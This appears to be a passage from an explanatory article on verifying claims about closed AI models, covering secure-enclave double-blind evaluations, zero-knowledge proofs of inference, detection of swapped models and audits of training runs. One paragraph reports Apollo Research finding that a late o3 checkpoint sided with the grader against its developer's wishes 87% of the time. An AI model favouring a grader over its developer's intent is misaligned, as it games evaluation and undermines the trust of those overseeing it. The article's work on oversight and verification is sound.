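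To interpret a score, readers most need the details in the table's last row, and companies could publish most of them right away. Claims that depend on the weights or on secret test questions are harder to check.

### Testing a model without seeing it

An outsider who tests a closed model normally has to trust the company not to keep the test questions. The company could instead give the outsider the model's weights, but it would then risk losing its most valuable asset.

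Evaluators have good reason to protect their questions. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops benchmarks, cites a rating of how well 26 AI benchmarks hold up over time. The median score was 5 out of 100. MLCommons' own safety test, AILuminate, scored 75, partly because the consortium keeps reserve questions private and can rotate them in.

In the summer of 2026, Google let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tested the model with unused AILuminate questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

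MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* describes the design:

1. Each side submits the code it wants to run, and the other side reviews it. Either side may black out sections that contain trade secrets, but those sections can use only approved functions, none of which can reach the network.
2. Once both sides approve, the enclave starts. The hardware issues a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running.
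3. Google sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The model answers inside the enclave, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answers and grade them.

The attestation is meant to show Google that the code can't leak the model's weights, and the evaluator that it can't leak the questions. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so the public knows that the method can work but not how safe Gemini is.

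The pilot also fell short of its design. Google could not rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts in time, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google that the enclave kept AVERI's questions hidden from Google.

Physical access makes this worse. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 enclaves protect against, and Google keeps the machines in its own buildings. A neutral host would reduce that worry. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclaves, describes a similar arrangement with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, in which the auditor supplies the test and the AI company supplies the weights. But the AI company then has to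 trust the host with its weights.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google call the tested model, Flash-Lite, "frontier class." That is generous, since Google had introduced Flash-Lite a year earlier as the cheapest model in its family. It fits on one H100, while the largest models run on many chips at once. The team next aims to extend the method to clusters of chips. Still, the pilot was a large step up from a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and AISI. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the rehearsal used only public material, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

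Encryption should not add much to the cost. The pilot's technical report, citing NVIDIA's measurements, puts the extra computing at under 5%. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper if companies can reuse them. Companies may soon have to, because an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028.

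### Proving which model answered

A test in an enclave applies only to the weights the company loaded for it, and customers might get different weights. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* on AI verification paid particular attention to this problem and thought current methods could probably solve it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such method, FlashProve. The company first publishes a commitment, c, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For each answer it then produces a proof of this statement:

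there are weights W such that fingerprint(W) = c and model(W, prompt) = answer.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that is quick to check and reveals nothing about W. If the company used different weights or altered the answer, it would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took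 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about a minute at the speed measured for single requests.

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it, so no company will do this for every customer. But Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the provider makes the proofs after the model has answered, so customers could wait for their answers and then demand proofs for a random few. If a provider secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a customer who checks 60 random answers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching it at least once. Proving one answer in a thousand would raise the provider's computing costs by only 7% to 9%.

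These proofs are even better suited to benchmark scores, because a company has to prove each score only once. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed packaging such proofs into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a certain score. At FlashProve's top speed of about 110 tokens a second, one H100 would take about an hour and a quarter to prove 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at a rental cost of less than $3.

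This would not yet work for the scores that companies advertise most. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and current models often write many thousands before answering a hard question. Anthropic itself calls the work intermediate progress.

Users also have to trust the software. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, partly because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program shouldn't let a false proof through, since the separate checking program would reject it, but the bug could leak information about the weights.

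### Catching a swapped model without a proof

A dishonest host usually swaps models to save money by answering with a smaller one, as Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. A customer can check for this with ordinary statistics. Suppose the real model, asked to name a random city, picks Paris 70% of the time, and the substitute picks it 50% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the 20-point difference is about three times its standard error, so the customer would probably notice. With ten answers from each, the same difference would be less than one standard error.

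This check needs reference answers known to come from the real model. Anyone with enough chips can generate them for an open-weight model. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare current answers with earlier ones. A difference shows that something changed, but it could be the weights, the system prompt or the temperature. A host that recognizes the test questions can also pass the check by sending only those questions to the real model.

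A host can provide stronger evidence by recording what happens inside the model. In *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A checker with the same weights reruns the text through the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The method suits open-weight models on rented servers, where the choice of host strongly affects test scores. For a closed model, the checker would have to be the company or someone it trusts with the weights.

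Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems warn that a dishonest host can evade statistical fingerprinting. Their alternative for open-weight models, CommitLLM, makes the host commit to its computation in a form that a customer can audit later. It is designed to be harder to evade than a statistical test and to require much less computation than a full cryptographic proof.

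### Proving how a company trained a model

A proof of training would show that running a particular program on particular data produced a particular set of weights. FlashProve's approach is far too expensive for a whole training run. It costs 72 times as much as the computation itself, so proving Grok 4's $490 million run would cost about $35 billion. Training is also harder to prove than answering because the weights keep changing. So far, cryptographic proofs of training have covered little beyond light fine-tuning of much smaller models.

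Spot checks are more realistic. During training, the company would publish fingerprints of its code, its data and a series of checkpoints. An auditor would later pick random stretches of the run, repeat each one from the preceding checkpoint, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of Grok 4's run would cost about $5 million.

Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. So the auditor has to accept small deviations, and a company could hide some cheating within them. The auditor also needs the company's data and code, so the work would have to happen inside the company or in an enclave.

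Spot checks are good at catching a company that faked a large part of its training history, but they can easily miss a small amount of cheating. The 500 answers above come to 500,000 tokens, which a company could hide among tens of trillions of training tokens. An auditor who repeated 1% of the run would have about a 1% chance of finding them. Searching the whole dataset for the test questions would work better, provided the fingerprints ensure that the dataset searched is the one the company really used.

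Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to inspect training runs rather than rely on cryptographic proofs. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes giving them access first to checkpoints, then to training data, and then to records of how developers responded to warning signs. Apollo has already tried the first kind of access on a training run of OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Tests of the finished model alone could not have shown that change. Evaluators could track the growth of any ability in the same way.

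### Access, old versions and logs

Companies could adopt several simpler measures now. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) finds that most outside assessors can still only send inputs and read outputs. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, finds that limited access often holds back their work and that different subjects need different kinds of access. For example, studying a model's confidence requires token probabilities, while studying the effects of post-training requires the model as it was before that training. Deeper access makes theft and copying easier, so companies could provide it through a research connection that gives each project only the access it needs.

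Long-term access to old versions, which Rogers suggested in 2023, might be less expensive than it sounds. A company could store a retired model's weights and load them for a few weeks a year, when researchers would book time. If the company had published a fingerprint of the weights before retiring the model, researchers could use a proof of inference to confirm that it was running the same version.

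Hicsonmez and colleagues propose an even less demanding check for research papers. They found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied, so they would settle for making results checkable. Authors would submit their experiment logs, including learning curves, for reviewers to compare with the paper. They would also submit the model's raw outputs and the scoring code, which a reviewer would rerun. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples. The simple one took about five minutes and the complicated one 45 minutes to an hour.

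These checks catch mistakes and make fraud harder, but they don't prevent it. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors can forge the output files, and that a model trained on the test data can produce logs that look normal. They also think logs raise almost no confidentiality problems. That may be true for most university research, but a frontier company's loss curves can be useful to competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged.

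### Checking a claim of 90%

Suppose a company announces that its new closed model scored 90% on a private test of 500 questions, which the company wrote and graded itself. The table lists reasons to doubt the claim and what could address each one.

| Doubt | What would address it | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company graded the answers wrongly | Publishing the answers and the grading code | That the model wrote the answers |
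| Another model or a person wrote the answers | A proof of inference | The proof software |
| The model had trained on the questions | New questions from an outsider, kept secret in an enclave | The enclave and whoever runs it |
| The company reported its best run of many | An outsider who sets the number of runs in advance | That the outsider reports every run |
| Customers get a weaker model | Proofs for random customer requests, using the fingerprint of the tested model | The proof software |
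| Nobody can repeat the test next year | Long-term access to the same version | That the company keeps its promise |
| The announced training method did not cause the result | Inspection of training records and comparison runs | The inspectors' judgment |

A proof of inference is of little use if the model had memorized the answers, because the proof would still be valid. An enclave can't keep questions secret from the company that wrote them. If the company publishes the questions and answers to dispel doubt, it can't use them as a private test again. An outsider should therefore write new questions, and the company should publish the fingerprint of its weights before the test begins.

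Suppose the model then gets 84% on 500 new questions of the same kind. The six-point drop is nearly three times its standard error of 2.1 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. The model may have been trained on the old questions, or the new ones may be harder. To find out which, the outsider could give both sets to several models that can't have been trained on either one. If those models also lose about six points, the new questions are probably harder and the company's 90% was fair.

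Verifying the score, the weights and the training records doesn't show that the company's training recipe would work a second time, because they all come from one successful run. A second run from a different random start might go worse, or an older recipe might have done as well with the same compute. The company could test this by training smaller models several times with each recipe while an evaluator watched. This would take far less compute than repeating the full run, but the result might not carry over to the large model.
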